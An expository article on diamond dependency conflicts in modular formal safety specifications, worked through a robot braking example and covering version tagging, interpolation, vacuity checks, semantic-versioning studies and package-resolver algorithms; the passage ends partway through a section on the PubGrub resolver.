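# Diamond dependency conflicts in safety specifications: when two modules rely on incompatible versions of a shared theory

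## How a shared theory comes to have two versions in one specification

A diamond dependency conflict occurs when two parts of a larger work depend on different versions of the same third part. Programmers know the problem from software libraries, but it can also arise in formal safety specifications, the mathematical documents in which engineers define what a machine must never do so that they can prove it never does it. The conflict often makes software fail to build or misbehave when it runs, but it may cause no symptoms in a specification. The two parts use the same symbol with different meanings, and the combined argument can still look like a valid proof.

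### Theories, modules and the diamond

A theory is a vocabulary of symbols together with the axioms and definitions that govern them. An axiom is a sentence assumed without proof, and a theorem is a sentence that follows from the axioms and definitions. A theory of braking might have symbols for speed, deceleration and stopping distance, a definition that relates the three, and an axiom that fixes the value of the deceleration. Logicians use the word "theory" a little more strictly. Sannella (1984), in *A Set-Theoretic Semantics for Clear*, separates the signature (the kinds of data and the operations on them) from the sentences that use it, and treats everything that follows from those sentences as the theory, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Two differently worded texts can therefore present the same theory, so a new version number does not always mean a new theory.

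A module is a part of a specification that imports theories and proves or states claims with them. Importing a theory means using its symbols and assuming its axioms. A module's interface consists of the definitions and theorems that other modules may use, but not the proofs. A version is the text of a theory at one release. When the maintainers of a theory change an axiom, they publish a new version, but the modules that other people wrote against the old one are not updated automatically. The theorems in those modules still hold under the old axioms, but an interface that lists only the theorems does not show that they depend on those axioms.

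Suppose that a specification, A, imports two modules, B and C, and that B and C both import a shared theory, D. The four form a diamond when drawn with A at the top and D at the bottom. The shape itself is harmless, but a diamond conflict arises when B relies on one version of D, C relies on another, and neither version can simply replace the other.

*Software Engineering at Google* illustrates the software case with a low-level library called libbase. Two other libraries, liba and libb, depend on it, and a program called libuser depends on both of them. If the maintainers of libbase make an incompatible change, liba and libb may not update at the same time, since they come from separate organisations. Neither team has made a mistake, because one library still works correctly with the old version and the other has moved to the new one. Only a developer who uses both libraries can discover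 the conflict, and that developer may not know libbase or liba well enough to fix it. The book also notes that a diamond can form at any depth in a network of dependencies, and that the shared item need not be a library. Two components that require different compilers have the same conflict, with the compiler acting as a hidden node at the bottom of the diagram. In a specification, the hidden node might be a unit of length or a convention about which direction counts as positive.

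### The braking example

For example, the specification for a mobile warehouse robot might include a shared theory, Braking, that gives the robot's guaranteed deceleration b and defines its stopping distance from speed v as v²/(2b). A robot that slows steadily at rate b takes v/b seconds to stop and averages a speed of v/2 over that time, so it travels v²/(2b).

Version 1 of Braking contains the axiom b = 4 m/s². Version 2 contains b = 2 m/s² instead, perhaps because someone remeasured the brakes on a wet floor. Everything else is the same, including the symbol names.

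The speed module imports version 1, and its interface includes the theorem that a robot moving at 2 m/s stops within 0.5 m, because 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5. The scanner module imports version 2. It describes a laser scanner that triggers the brakes when an obstacle is 0.8 m away, and its interface includes the theorem that the robot does not hit the obstacle if its stopping distance is at most 0.8 m.

| | Braking, version 1 | Braking, version 2 |
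|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed deceleration b | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Stopping distance at 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Within the scanner's 0.8 m? | Yes | No |

An engineer who assembles the modules sees two theorems about the stopping distance in Braking. If the assembly tool matches symbols by name alone, the theorems together appear to prove that there is no contact, because the robot stops within 0.5 m and 0.5 is less than 0.8. Each theorem is correct for the version it uses, but "stopping distance" means v²/8 in the first and v²/4 in the second. Under version 2 the robot needs 1.0 m to stop, so the condition of the scanner theorem fails and the scanner module offers no assurance about this robot. If version 2 is accurate, a robot that starts to brake 0.8 m from a stationary obstacle will hit it at about 0.9 m/s.

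The effect of the mismatch depends on which module has which version. If the speed module had used b = 2 and the scanner module b = 4, the speed theorem would have given 1.0 m, the comparison with 0.8 m would have failed, and the engineer would have had no proof. The same mismatch can therefore produce either a missing proof or a false one, and only a missing proof gives the engineer a reason to look for the cause.

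### Why safety models come in parts

This problem matters mainly when a specification has more than one author, as some of the more ambitious plans for AI safety assume it will. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a family of approaches that aim at quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour, built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and it must support queries about what would happen as a result of a given output. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, a machine-checkable proof or other evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the warehouse, Braking and the description of the scanner belong to the world model, "no contact" is the safety specification,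 and the two joined theorems would be accepted as the certificate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation as a certificate, and they allow for an inaccurate world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 0.90. This adjustment is sensible for a model that may be inaccurate, but it requires a single model in which the proof holds. No choice of ε can fix the braking example, because the speed theorem assumes that b is 4, the scanner theorem assumes that b is 2, and nobody has proved "no contact" under either assumption.

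The same proposal gives reasons to expect many modules. A world model that engineers could verify all the way down to physics would take an immense amount of computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining approximate models as modules of one another, much as science treats a fluid as made of molecules and the molecules as made of atoms. They allow a single system to mix levels of rigour, with strong models of the sensors and weaker ones of the people nearby. On their scale of safety specifications, one of the higher levels consists of compositional specifications whose parts AI systems write and humans audit. Auditing each part separately, however carefully, would miss the conflict in the braking example, because neither the speed module nor the scanner module contains an error.

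The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, is paying for tools to build such models. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59m and says the aim is to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems, including those in which software controls physical equipment. It describes a proof certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, composed with a world model, satisfies its specification. Dalrymple (2024), in *Programme Discussion Report*, described the planned modelling language as a workbench for stakeholders, domain experts and AI assistants to use together. He judged the existing schemes for digital twins (computer models that mirror a physical system) inadequate for expressing probabilistic models of real systems or for keeping those models under version control.

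*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives AI a larger share of the work. Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected in the original plan, and that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme therefore moved £18m from fine-tuning machine learning models to tooling, and chose to apply its work first to cybersecurity. Ammann expects AI agents and human experts to develop models together, with agents as the heaviest users of the new languages. She also wants organisations to be able to share verified components with their assurance claims intact, so that one team can build on another's work.

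Those expectations make diamonds more likely. Exchange between organisations is where liba and libb drift apart, and agents working in parallel, each on its own replica of the common store, could produce new versions of a shared theory faster than any person could follow. ARIA's researchers are also looking for a common mathematical foundation in which many modelling languages can coexist. Such a foundation should make modules easier to connect, but it would not remove the conflict, because the two versions of Braking are already in the same language.

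### One copy of a shared theory

The question of what it means for two theories to share a third is older than any of these plans. Rod Burstall and Joseph Goguen took it up in Clear, a specification language that they introduced in 1977 and gave a full mathematical semantics in 1980. In *Tossing Algebraic Flowers down the Great Divide*, Goguen recalls that researchers already knew how to specify individual data types as theories, so the next step was to connect the theories, and a description of the connections would then be a design for a system. There was also a practical motive, since a large system specified as one flat list of axioms would, as Sannella notes, be impossible to understand.

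Sannella illustrates sharing with a diamond. A theory called Bool supplies the truth values true and false. Boolopns extends Bool with operations such as "and" and "or". Nat extends Bool with the natural numbers, and it needs the truth values because testing whether two numbers are equal returns one. The sum of Boolopns and Nat should contain Bool only once. If it contained Bool twice, a comparison of two numbers would return a truth value from one copy, but "and" would accept only truth values from the other, so nobody could write "x equals y and y equals z".

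Clear therefore needs a test for whether two theories are the same theory rather than merely alike. Burstall and Goguen compared this to the programming language LISP, which has one test for whether two lists look alike and a stricter one for whether they occupy the same cells in memory. Sharing in Clear follows the stricter test. Sannella implements it by tagging each symbol with the theory in which it originated. Two symbols merge in a sum only if their names and tags both match. The tags can be arbitrary codes, as long as different things with the same name get different tags.

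For the robot, the result depends on the tag. If the tag is "Braking", the two stopping distances merge, and the combined specification contains both b = 4 and b = 2, a contradiction that a consistency check could expose. If the tag is "Braking, version 2", the symbols remain distinct. The speed theorem then no longer satisfies the condition of the scanner theorem, so the false proof disappears, but the engineer is left with no proof of safety. Clear does not determine which tag is right, because it does not provide for versions. In Sannella's account, each name of a constant theory stands for exactly one theory.

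Goguen and Burstall, in *Institutions* (1992), later generalised the method to any logical system whose vocabularies can be combined suitably. The small theories and the maps that identify their common parts determine the large theory. For a single diamond, mathematicians call the result a pushout. If two parts use the same name for unrelated things, the remedy is to rename one of them. The person who supplies the maps decides what counts as shared.

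Builders of mathematical libraries still work in this tradition. Carette, O'Connor and Sharoda (2018), in *Building on the Diamonds between Theories*, find diamonds "a blessing rather than a curse", because a diamond records what two theories have in common. Their example starts from the monoid, a set with an associative operation and a neutral element. They form the theory of commutative groups by combining groups and commutative monoids over one copy of the theory of monoids, and results about commutative monoids then carry over without new proofs. They also explain why software cannot always guess what to share. A ring contains the theory of monoids twice, once for addition and once for multiplication, and there is no reason to treat either copy as the real one, so a person has to state which is meant.

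Their optimism is reasonable for algebra, where the definition of a monoid does not depend on test results. But a theory such as Braking makes a claim about a machine, and new tests may force its maintainers to revise a figure while other people's proofs still depend on the old one.

### Four remedies

An engineer who finds two versions of a shared theory in one specification can respond in four ways. Agreement makes every module use the same version. The speed module might move to version 2, for example, which would show that its robot needs 1.0 m to stop. Isolation gives each module its own separately named copy of the version it was written with, so the two stopping distances become different symbols. Translation uses a checked mapping to restate claims made with one version in the terms of the other. The version 2 distance is twice the version 1 distance at any given speed, so "within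 0.5 m" becomes "within 1.0 m". Proof under both versions requires the whole safety argument to hold under each, without deciding which is right. The robot might meet this requirement at 1.7 m/s, where it stops in about 0.36 m under version 1 and 0.72 m under version 2.

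## Testing whether two versions really conflict

Every remedy takes work, and different version numbers are weak evidence that one is needed. Version 2 of a theory may differ from version 1 only in a comment, or in a lemma that neither module uses. Two modules can also name the same version yet rely on different assumptions, if one author copied part of the text and edited the copy. Three tests settle most cases, and each takes more work than the one before. The engineer lists the routes by which each theory enters the specification, reads the version labels, and then compares the theories themselves.

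### Listing the routes

Direct imports are easy to list, but many dependencies are indirect. A route planner for the warehouse robot that never imports Braking would still depend on version 1 if it used the speed module's theorem. The engineer therefore has to follow imports from module to module until no new theory appears. Package managers do this automatically. *Package Managers à la Carte* (Gibb, Ferris and colleagues, 2026) defines an installation as valid only if every chosen package's dependencies are also among the chosen packages. A resolver that cannot find a valid installation stops with an error.

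Declared imports may not list everything a module depends on. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of changes that break other people's code. One study of Maven, the main repository for Java libraries, found that 61% of client projects called functions from libraries they had never declared. In a study of npm, the JavaScript package manager, indirect dependencies caused 58% of the breaking changes that led to failures, compared with about a fifth in Maven.

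A theory can also enter a module as a copy, which a list of imports would not show. Carette and O'Connor (2012), in *Theory Presentation Combinators*, imagine an author who types the commutative law, x∗y = y∗x, into the theory of monoids and later types it again into the theory of groups. They say there is "no real way to tell" whether the second line is the same axiom as the first.

Numbers are even harder to trace. The Java compiler copies the value of a fixed constant into each program that uses it, as Chen and colleagues explain. If a library's maintainers raise a retry limit from 3 to 5, a program that nobody recompiles still retries 3 times and gives no error. The 0.5 m in the speed module's theorem is this kind of constant. Its author calculated it from b = 4, but the finished theorem no longer mentions b, so a search for b would miss the theorem.

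### How far to trust version labels

Most package managers expect release numbers of the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. Under this convention, called semantic versioning, maintainers raise the major number for an incompatible change, the minor number for a compatible addition and the patch number for a bug fix. If one module imported Braking 1.3 and another imported Braking 1.4, the version numbers would rule out a conflict, provided that the maintainers had followed the convention, but software maintainers often don't follow it.

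The newest figures, for Rust, come from *CratesBump* (Hassnain, 2026). Hassnain sampled 450 pairs of consecutive releases, each from a different package, and ran a program to compare their public interfaces. The program could check 305 pairs, including 204 minor and patch releases, and flagged 31 of those 204 as needing a new major number. Hassnain read the code of all 31 and confirmed 24 real breaks, which affected 14.9% of the minor releases and 8.7% of the patch releases. In 20 of the 24, ordinary code that uses the package stops compiling. The sample is small (the 95% interval for minor releases runs from 9.2% to 23.1%), but the rates are lower bounds because the program cannot detect changes in behaviour.

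Older studies of other languages found higher rates. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found breaking changes in 37.9% of minor upgrades and 25.1% of patch upgrades of Go libraries, or 28.6% of the two together. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) found a combined rate of 20.1% for Maven. Method may partly explain the differences between languages. Hassnain took one release per package, so the Rust rates describe a typical package, whereas the Go study counted every release. An earlier scan of Rust shows how much the unit of counting matters. *Accelerating package expansion in Rust through development of a semantic versioning tool* (2023) covered 14,389 releases of the 1,000 most downloaded packages and found violations in 173 packages, each confirmed by a short program that the release breaks. Hassnain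 quotes a rate of only 3.2% from an earlier study of the 1,000 most downloaded packages.

Maintainers now follow semantic versioning more consistently. In Maven, the share of minor and patch releases with breaking changes fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. In Go, the share of all upgrades that follow the convention rose from 63.7% in 2018 to 92.2% in 2023. But even one violation in ten is too many for a safety claim that depends on dozens of imports.

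The meaning of a version label also depends on the rule used to read it. Read literally, a step from 0.4.5 to 0.5.0 is a compatible addition. Cargo, Rust's package manager, treats the same step as a breaking change because it counts the leftmost non-zero number as the major one. Hassnain applied both readings to about two million pairs of releases and got different results for 82.3% of them.

Version labels can also indicate a conflict where none exists. A new major number shows that something changed incompatibly, but the module may not use the part that changed. Li and colleagues found that only 3.1% of the breaking changes in Go libraries affected client programs. Skeet, who maintains the .NET date library Noda Time, proposes a quick check. Suppose an application needs version 3.0 of the library and one of its other dependencies uses version 2.4.7. A tool could list everything the dependency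 uses from 2.4.7 and look for anything missing from 3.0. If nothing is missing, the dependency will probably work with 3.0, although Skeet notes that the check ignores changes in behaviour.

The same check works for theories, since many proof assistants can print the axioms a theorem depends on. The speed module's theorem gives the stopping distance as 0.5 m, so its list would include b = 4. If the module had left the result as v²/(2b), its proof would have used only the definition of stopping distance, and the new value of b would not have affected it.

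### Conflicts that give no error

Most interface checks compare names and types, so they would find no conflict over the symbol b, which has the same type in both versions of Braking. Li and colleagues' checker does a little better because the 39 kinds of breaking change it detects include a new value for a public constant.

When a Java program includes two versions of a library, Java loads one and ignores the other. In *Will Dependency Conflicts Affect My Program's Semantics?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that 73.1% of 1,654 projects had at least one function with the same name and types in both versions but different code. This figure overstates the problem, because a programmer can rewrite a function without changing its results. The team therefore built a tool that generates tests, runs them against each version and compares the outcomes. The tool found 150 real conflicts in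 29 of 92 projects, and developers confirmed 81.8% of the reports as bugs.

Random tests would have missed many of the 75 known conflicts that Wang and colleagues studied. They looked at the objects that a test had to construct to expose these conflicts. Nearly all of the objects needed an input, and 97.8% of those that did had at least one input with a specific value that a random generator would hardly ever produce. An engineer who compares two versions of a theory at a few sample values could miss a conflict for the same reason.

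Silent changes can have large effects. The review by Chen and colleagues includes a case from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, whose maintainers changed one default setting between versions 0.21 and 0.22. The same client code classified 5% of the test examples correctly with the old version and 82% with the new one, with no error message either time. This change improved accuracy, but the reverse change would also have given users no warning.

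*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that maintainers had documented only 27.7% of behavioural incompatibilities, so release notes are a poor guide to them. Reading the changed code is seldom practical either, because the two library versions differed by a median of 115,866 lines across 100 cases that the team collected. Their method runs the failing test under both versions, records each call into the library and looks for calls whose results differ. If a date function starts to return "11/08/2026" instead of "2026-08-11", the result of a later function that prints the page will also differ, so the method picks the earlier call. AI agents that received this evidence solved up to 17% more cases than agents without it.

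An engineer can replay a proof in the same way. The two versions of Braking give different stopping distances, which permit different speeds, but the first difference in the replay is the value of b. But the method needs a visible failure to start from, and the joined proof in the braking example does not fail.

### Sorting the difference

In the third test, the engineer compares the theories directly by matching their symbols and then trying to prove each version's axioms from the other's. If the proofs succeed in both directions, the two versions present the same theory. If they succeed in only one direction, the version whose axioms imply the other's is stronger or larger. If they succeed in neither, the versions may contradict each other, or each may assume something that the other leaves open.

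| Difference | Example in Braking | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | b becomes "decel" | Each version proves the other once the names match |
| Harmless addition | A new symbol for stopping time, defined as v/b | The new version proves the old one and adds nothing about the old symbols |
| Stronger assumption | b ≥ 2 becomes b ≥ 4 | The new version proves the old one, but the old one does not prove the new |
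| Contradiction | b = 4 becomes b = 2 | The two versions together prove everything |
| Same words, new meaning | b = 4 stays, but b now describes an empty robot | Nothing |

A renaming has to be one-to-one, and Carette and colleagues insist on this because otherwise it can merge two concepts. If an older version of Braking had separate symbols for the deceleration of a full robot and an empty one, renaming both to b would produce a new and much stronger theory.

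Logicians consider an addition to a theory harmless if the result is a conservative extension, meaning that it proves everything the old theory proves and no new theorems in the old vocabulary. Defining a new symbol in terms of old ones always produces a conservative extension. For example, defining stopping time as v/b, speed divided by deceleration, doesn't change any facts about speed or deceleration. A conservative extension of a consistent theory is also consistent, so an engineer who knows that an addition is conservative doesn't need to check again for contradictions.

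Some additions look harmless but change what a theory implies about its existing symbols. Suppose the old version states b ≥ 2, and a new version adds a symbol g for tyre grip, with the axioms b = 10g and g ≥ 0.4. A text comparison would show only new material, but the new axioms imply b ≥ 4, a statement in the old vocabulary that the old version did not prove. A maintainer who followed semantic versioning could easily publish this as a minor release.

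No program can decide, for every pair of first-order theories, whether one extends the other conservatively, so a prover may run out of time without an answer. But many theories of physical quantities use only polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, and for those a decision procedure exists, though it can be slow.

### Combining theories over a common part

When neither version proves the other, the engineer has to examine what happens if the specification includes both. The pushout defines this combination precisely. It contains one copy of what the two theories share, plus what is specific to each, and nothing else.

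In the example from Carette and colleagues, groups and commutative monoids share the monoid and its operation ∘. The theory of groups adds an inverse for every element, and the theory of commutative monoids adds the law x∘y = y∘x. The pushout has one operation with both properties. If the monoid had been included twice, the result would have two operations, one with inverses and one that is commutative, and no axiom would connect them.

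The maps that identify the common part do not determine its name. If one author calls the underlying set V and another calls it W, the pushout has one set with no obvious name. Carette and colleagues let the user choose the name because an invented one would mean nothing to readers.

A diamond conflict has no single theory at the bottom of the diagram, so the engineer has to choose the common part. This choice has the same effect as choosing a tag in Clear. If the common part is Braking without any figure for the deceleration, the pushout has a single deceleration b with two values. If the common part is arithmetic alone, the two decelerations stay separate. Both are correct pushouts. The combined theory is mathematically guaranteed to exist, but its axioms may be inconsistent.

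### Finding the sentence in dispute

If both versions use the same symbol b, the combined theory contains b = 4 and b = 2, so it proves 4 = 2. Subtracting 2 from both sides and halving gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by any number shows that every number equals 0. The theory therefore proves that the robot's stopping distance is 0 m at every speed, so even at 100 m/s it stops within the scanner's 0.8 m. Each step is valid, so a proof checker would accept the argument. It would also accept a proof that the robot hits the obstacle, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, a principle called explosion.

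The source of the conflict is easy to see in this case. In a large specification, the contradiction may emerge only after hundreds of proof steps involving symbols that only one of the modules uses, and the owners need to know what they disagree about. Two theorems from the 1950s show that, in first-order logic, the disagreement can always be stated in terms both owners can read. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists", where "for all" and "there exists" range over individual objects.

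ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, survey both results. Craig's interpolation theorem concerns a sentence φ that implies a sentence ψ. It states that there is always a third sentence, θ, such that φ implies θ, θ implies ψ, and θ uses only symbols that occur in both φ and ψ. For example, "there is a cat, and all cats are big and green" implies "something big is a cat or a dog". The sentence "there is a big cat" lies between the two, without the word "green" or the word "dog".

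Robinson's joint consistency theorem applies this to whole theories. Two theories are consistent together exactly when no sentence in their shared vocabulary is provable in one and refutable in the other. Half of this is obvious, since a theory that contains both a sentence and its negation is inconsistent. The other half follows from Craig's theorem:

1. Suppose that the union of theories T₁ and T₂ is inconsistent. A proof of the contradiction has finitely many steps, so it uses finitely many axioms.
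2. Let α be the conjunction of the axioms it uses from T₁, and β the conjunction of those from T₂. The two cannot both be true, so α implies not-β.
3. By Craig's theorem there is a sentence θ in the shared vocabulary such that α implies θ and θ implies not-β.
4. T₁ therefore proves θ. T₂ proves β, and β rules out θ, so T₂ refutes θ.

Such a sentence θ is an interpolant for the conflict. An inconsistent union always has one, however many private symbols the two modules contain. For the two versions of Braking, "b > 3" is an interpolant because it follows from version 1 and contradicts version 2. The owners of the speed and scanner modules can discuss this sentence without understanding each other's modules.

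Interpolants are not unique. Any sentence "b > t" with 2 ≤ t < 4 is an interpolant here, but some are more informative to the owners than others. To stop from 2 m/s within 0.8 m, a robot needs a deceleration of at least 2²/(2 × 0.8) = 2.5 m/s², so the interpolant "b ≥ 2.5" states the exact condition on which this safety claim depends.

These sentences use numbers and comparison signs, so both modules must share a theory of arithmetic. Ten Cate and Comer prove that an interpolant relative to a background theory always exists if it may use the theory's symbols. Without those symbols, an interpolant might not exist. For example, if one side expresses that a number is positive by writing it as y + 1, and the other writes x > 0, no sentence without arithmetic symbols can interpolate between them.

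Automated provers can compute interpolants from a proof of the contradiction. One method in Vampire, a first-order logic prover, relies on local proofs, in which each step uses only one side's vocabulary. *Interpolation with Automated First-Order Reasoning (2025)* gives a pair of formulas for which this method fails. In terms of brakes, one module states that unit A holds under every load, and the other states that no unit holds under load K. These statements conflict over unit A under load K, but a step that mentions both A and K mixes the two modules' private names, which a local proof does not allow. The interpolant "some unit holds under every load" still exists, and other methods can find it.

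The theorems allow infinite structures, and they can fail if the specification concerns only finite ones. Suppose that one module divides a fleet of robots into pairs, and another divides the same fleet into pairs and one group of three. In any finite fleet the modules contradict each other, because the first requires an even number of robots and the second an odd number. If each module has its own word for its groups, the modules share no vocabulary except equality. No first-order sentence in that vocabulary separates the two, as ten Cate and Comer show with the same construction. The guarantee also fails inside some restricted languages that engineers choose because a program can always decide consistency in them. In the two-variable fragment, whose sentences use at most two variables, two conflicting theories still have an interpolant, but it may need more variables than the language allows.

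### A consistent union that assumes too much

A consistent union can still be unsafe to use. Maintainers often state a guarantee as a bound. If version 1 contains b ≥ 4 and version 2 contains b ≥ 2, the union is consistent, since b = 4 satisfies both, and by Robinson's theorem no interpolant exists. But the union is equivalent to b ≥ 4 alone. The scanner's owner assumed only 2 m/s², and the combined theory replaces that with the stronger figure without producing a contradiction.

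With a 0.8 m zone, the combined theory permits any speed for which v²/(2 × 4) ≤ 0.8, or up to about 2.53 m/s. A robot whose real deceleration is 2 m/s² needs 6.4/(2 × 2) = 1.6 m to stop from that speed, so it would reach the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s. Version 2 alone would have limited the speed to 1.79 m/s, and the robot would have stopped in time.

Version labels would not help. In software, a release usually counts as compatible if everything that worked before still works. Every theorem that follows from b ≥ 2 also follows from b ≥ 4, so a maintainer who strengthens the axiom breaks no proof and could fairly call the change minor. That promise of compatibility would be reasonable for a program, but in a theory about brakes the new axiom is a claim about the world that may be false, and more proofs now depend on it.

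A check for conservative extension can detect this problem, which a consistency check cannot find. The statement b ≥ 4 is in the vocabulary of version 2 and follows from the union but not from version 2 alone, so the union is not a conservative extension of version 2. The engineer can use a solver to find a value that one version allows and the other forbids. For these versions it might return b = 3, which describes a robot that the scanner's owner planned for and the speed module's owner ruled out.

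### Detecting vacuous proofs

A vacuous proof succeeds only because its assumptions contradict each other or never hold, and the proof from 4 = 2 is the extreme case. To detect a vacuous proof, an engineer removes the safety claim and uses a solver to look for values that satisfy all the remaining axioms. Finding such values shows that the axioms are consistent, but if the solver proves that none exist, no certificate built on those axioms is evidence of safety. The engineer can also run a prover to search for a contradiction, but an hour without finding one is weak evidence of consistency, because the shortest derivation may be too long for the prover to find.

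For theories about objects and relations, a program called a model finder searches for a small structure in which every axiom holds. It may fail even when the theory is consistent. Suppose a theory treats time as an ordered series of instants with no first or last. Every instant then has another after it, so no finite structure satisfies the axioms, and a model finder that tries 2 instants, then 3, then 4 will never succeed.

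Consistent axioms can still allow a vacuous proof. Consider the claim "whenever the scanner detects an obstacle, the robot stops in time". If another module implies that the scanner never detects anything, the claim is true whether or not the robot can stop in time. The axioms still have a model, so a satisfiability check passes. Vacuity checking looks for this problem by changing part of the claim and rerunning the proof. If "whenever the scanner detects an obstacle, the robot hits it" can also be proved, the scanner never detects an obstacle. Alternatively, the engineer can ask for a witness, here a run in which the scanner detects an obstacle and the robot stops.

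Vacuous proofs are common. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, 2001) reports that in hardware verification at IBM, about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. The figure covers every cause of vacuity, so it does not show how often conflicting versions are to blame. But it suggests that a team should expect vacuous proofs in a new specification and test for them each time it adds a module. Joining two consistent modules can make a condition unreachable even though each module allowed it on its own, and mappings between ontologies cause similar contradictions.

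### Changes that leave every proof intact

These tests compare only what the maintainers wrote down, so they can miss a change in a theory's meaning that leaves its text the same. Suppose both versions of Braking contain b = 4, but the engineers behind version 1 measured a fully loaded robot and those behind version 2 measured an empty one. Every proof works under both versions. The union is consistent, no interpolant exists, and a vacuity check finds nothing wrong. If a loaded robot of the newer type can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 1.0 m to stop from 2 m/s, while both versions give 0.5 m.

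Units can cause the same trouble. The formula v²/(2b) holds in feet as well as in metres, so a maintainer could switch units without breaking any theorem that leaves v and b as variables. The error would appear only when someone compared a distance in feet with the scanner's 0.8 m.

Logic can narrow the search for such changes. Padoa's method, described by ten Cate and Comer, tests whether a theory fixes the meaning of one symbol in terms of the others. The engineer looks for two structures that satisfy the theory and agree on the other symbols but differ on that one. If no such pair exists, Beth's definability theorem guarantees that the symbol has an explicit definition in terms of the others. In Braking, any two of a moving robot's speed, deceleration and stopping distance determine the third, so a reviewer who has confirmed that both teams measure speed and deceleration in the same way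 does not need to check stopping distance separately. That confirmation has to come from the teams' written measurement procedures or from tests with a loaded robot and a tape measure.

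## Choosing one version by rule

If two versions of a theory really conflict, the most direct remedy is to choose one version for every module to use. Package managers have automated this choice since 1998, when the Linux distribution Debian introduced APT, a tool that selects compatible versions of programs and libraries from the constraints their maintainers declare. Later package managers follow different rules. Given the speed and scanner modules, one would stop with an error, another would use version 1 of Braking for both, and a third would use version 2 for both. The choice of rule can determine whether the engineer ends up with a false proof of a safety claim.

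### The problem a resolver solves

Gibb and colleagues surveyed more than thirty package managers and reduced their common core to a small formal system, the Package Calculus. A package is a name together with a version. Each dependency of a package gives another name and the set of versions that would satisfy it. A resolution is a set of packages that meets three conditions:

- Root inclusion: the set contains the package that the user wants to install.
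- Dependency closure: for every dependency of every package in the set, the set contains one of the acceptable versions.
- Version uniqueness: the set never contains two versions of the same name.

In the warehouse robot example, Robot 1 depends on Speed 1 and Scanner 1. Speed 1 accepts only Braking 1, and Scanner 1 accepts only Braking 2. Any resolution must contain Robot 1 by root inclusion, and therefore Speed 1, Scanner 1, and both versions of Braking by dependency closure. Version uniqueness forbids two versions of Braking, so no resolution exists. If Speed 1 instead accepted Braking 1 or 2, and Scanner 1 accepted Braking 2 or 3, there would be exactly one resolution, with Braking 2.

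Anyone can quickly check a proposed resolution against the three conditions, but finding one can be much harder. Twenty packages with ten versions each allow 10²⁰ combinations. Gibb and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof shows how to rewrite 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, as a set of packages.

The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses. Each clause offers three conditions on variables that can be true or false, and the task is to choose values that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. Take the clauses "x or y or z" and "not-x or y or not-z". The translation has three steps:

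1. Each variable becomes a package with two versions, "true" and "false".
2. Each clause becomes a package with three versions, one for each condition. The version for "not-x", for example, depends on the "false" version of x.
3. The root depends on every clause package and accepts any of its versions.

A resolution has to pick one condition from each clause and make it hold. Picking "x" from the first clause and "not-x" from the second would require both versions of x, which uniqueness forbids. This clash is a diamond, with the root at the top, the two clauses in the middle and x at the bottom. Picking "y" from both clauses works, so setting y to true satisfies the formula. A resolver that was fast on every set of packages would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem. Without version uniqueness, a resolver could settle each dependency separately, without a search. Some package managers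 relax uniqueness and install several versions side by side, but agreement requires version uniqueness.

### Solvers that find an answer or prove there is none

Real collections of packages are usually much easier than the worst case, so many package managers use complete solvers. A complete solver finds a resolution if one exists and otherwise proves that none does. One common method translates the problem back into logic, with a true-or-false variable for each package. For the robot, the translation consists of six statements:

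1. Robot 1 is in the set.
2. If Robot 1 is in the set, so is Speed 1.
3. If Robot 1 is in the set, so is Scanner 1.
4. If Speed 1 is in the set, so is Braking 1.
5. If Scanner 1 is in the set, so is Braking 2.
6. Braking 1 and Braking 2 are not both in the set.

The first five statements force both versions of Braking into the set and the sixth rules that out, so the solver has proved that the versions conflict. When resolutions exist, there may be several with no clear best one. Suppose Robot accepted versions 1 and 2 of both modules, but Speed 2 worked only with Scanner 1. A solver set to favor new releases could choose Speed 2 with Scanner 1 or Speed 1 with Scanner 2, and neither is newer for both modules.

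Early resolvers took shortcuts that could make them miss a valid solution. In 2007 Tucker and colleagues adapted Debian's apt-get to use a complete solver and named the result Opium. In their simulated upgrades, the original apt-get failed at least once to find a valid installation that existed for 23.3% of Debian users. *Pub's New Constraint Solver* (2013) describes the same weakness in the first resolver for Pub, the package manager of the Dart programming language. That resolver always finished in a predictable time but sometimes reported failure when a solution existed. An engineer who gets such a report cannot tell whether the versions conflict or the program gave up too soon. A later Pub resolver could search for so long that, according to Dart's announcement of its replacement, it might as well have been in an infinite loop.

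Natalie Weizenbaum developed the replacement, PubGrub, in 2018. Several other package managers have since adopted it, including Poetry for Python and Bundler for Ruby. PubGrub tentatively picks a version, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. It records the cause of each dead end as an "incompatibility", a set of statements that cannot all be true, so that it can avoid the same conflict elsewhere in the search.

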